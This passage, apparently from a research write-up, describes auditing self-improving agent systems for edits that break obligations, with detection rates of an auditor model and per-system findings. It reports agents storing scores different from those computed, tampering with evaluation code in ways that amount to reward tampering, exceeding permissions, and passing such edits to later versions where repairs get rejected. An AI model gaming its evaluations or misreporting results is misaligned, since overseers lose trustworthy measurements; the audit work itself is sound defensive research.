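- *selection*, which decides what to keep;
- *recording*, which stores versions and results;
- *propagation*, which supplies code, records or memory to later rounds.

The second axis is the obligation that the edit breaks:

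| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure |
| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permissions |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data remain intact |
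| Provenance and source attribution | Each result has the right version, run and source |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing |

For example, an agent that stores a different score from the one it computed breaks representational fidelity in recording. The classification depends only on what changed in the code, not on the model's intent or whether the edit helped the agent. The audit therefore counts broken obligations, which may not be attempts to cheat.

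To choose an auditor, Wang and colleagues inserted pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. GPT 5.6 Luna, an inexpensive language model, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A larger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3% and cost about 30 times as much. They used Luna to audit the published runs of five systems:

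| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace and shared settings, not its own harness. The others improve agents or their workflows.

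The lowest rates could include many false alarms. If each round contained three harmless edits that looked as much like tampering as those in the test, and Luna judged each independently, it would flag at least one in about 18% of rounds, which is close to AFlow's whole rate. False alarms alone would explain HyperAgents' rate only if each round contained about 20 such edits. Ordinary edits may be easier to judge, since Wang and colleagues designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

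The systems also broke different obligations. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, where an edit can amount to reward function tampering. In ADAS, the largest group (42%) concerned execution, and nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance. An auditor that checked only for inflated scores would miss many of these findings.

### Edits that later versions inherit

In most of the earlier experiments, an agent that moved a block or covered a camera affected only one episode, because the environment was reset before the next, but a self-improving agent passes its edits on to later versions. Suppose version A solves 60% of its tasks and version B solves 55%, but B contains an edit that adds 10 points to its score. B appears to solve 65%, so the system keeps it and builds the next versions from it. If a later version removes the edit, its score drops by 10 points and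 the system is likely to reject the repair.

The audit doesn't show how often this happens. A bad edit can also survive because it came with a real improvement, or because nobody removed it. But in HyperAgents and DGM, the two systems with long runs, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. In runs of 20 rounds or fewer, few findings accumulated, and some final agents had none.

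The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which judges each rewrite by its present utility function. A self-improving agent could borrow part of that rule by scoring each new version with the evaluation code from before the change. Version B would then score 55% and lose to A. But this protects only against new edits to the evaluation code. If the code already contained a fault, the system would keep using that code to judge every later version, including one that fixed the fault.
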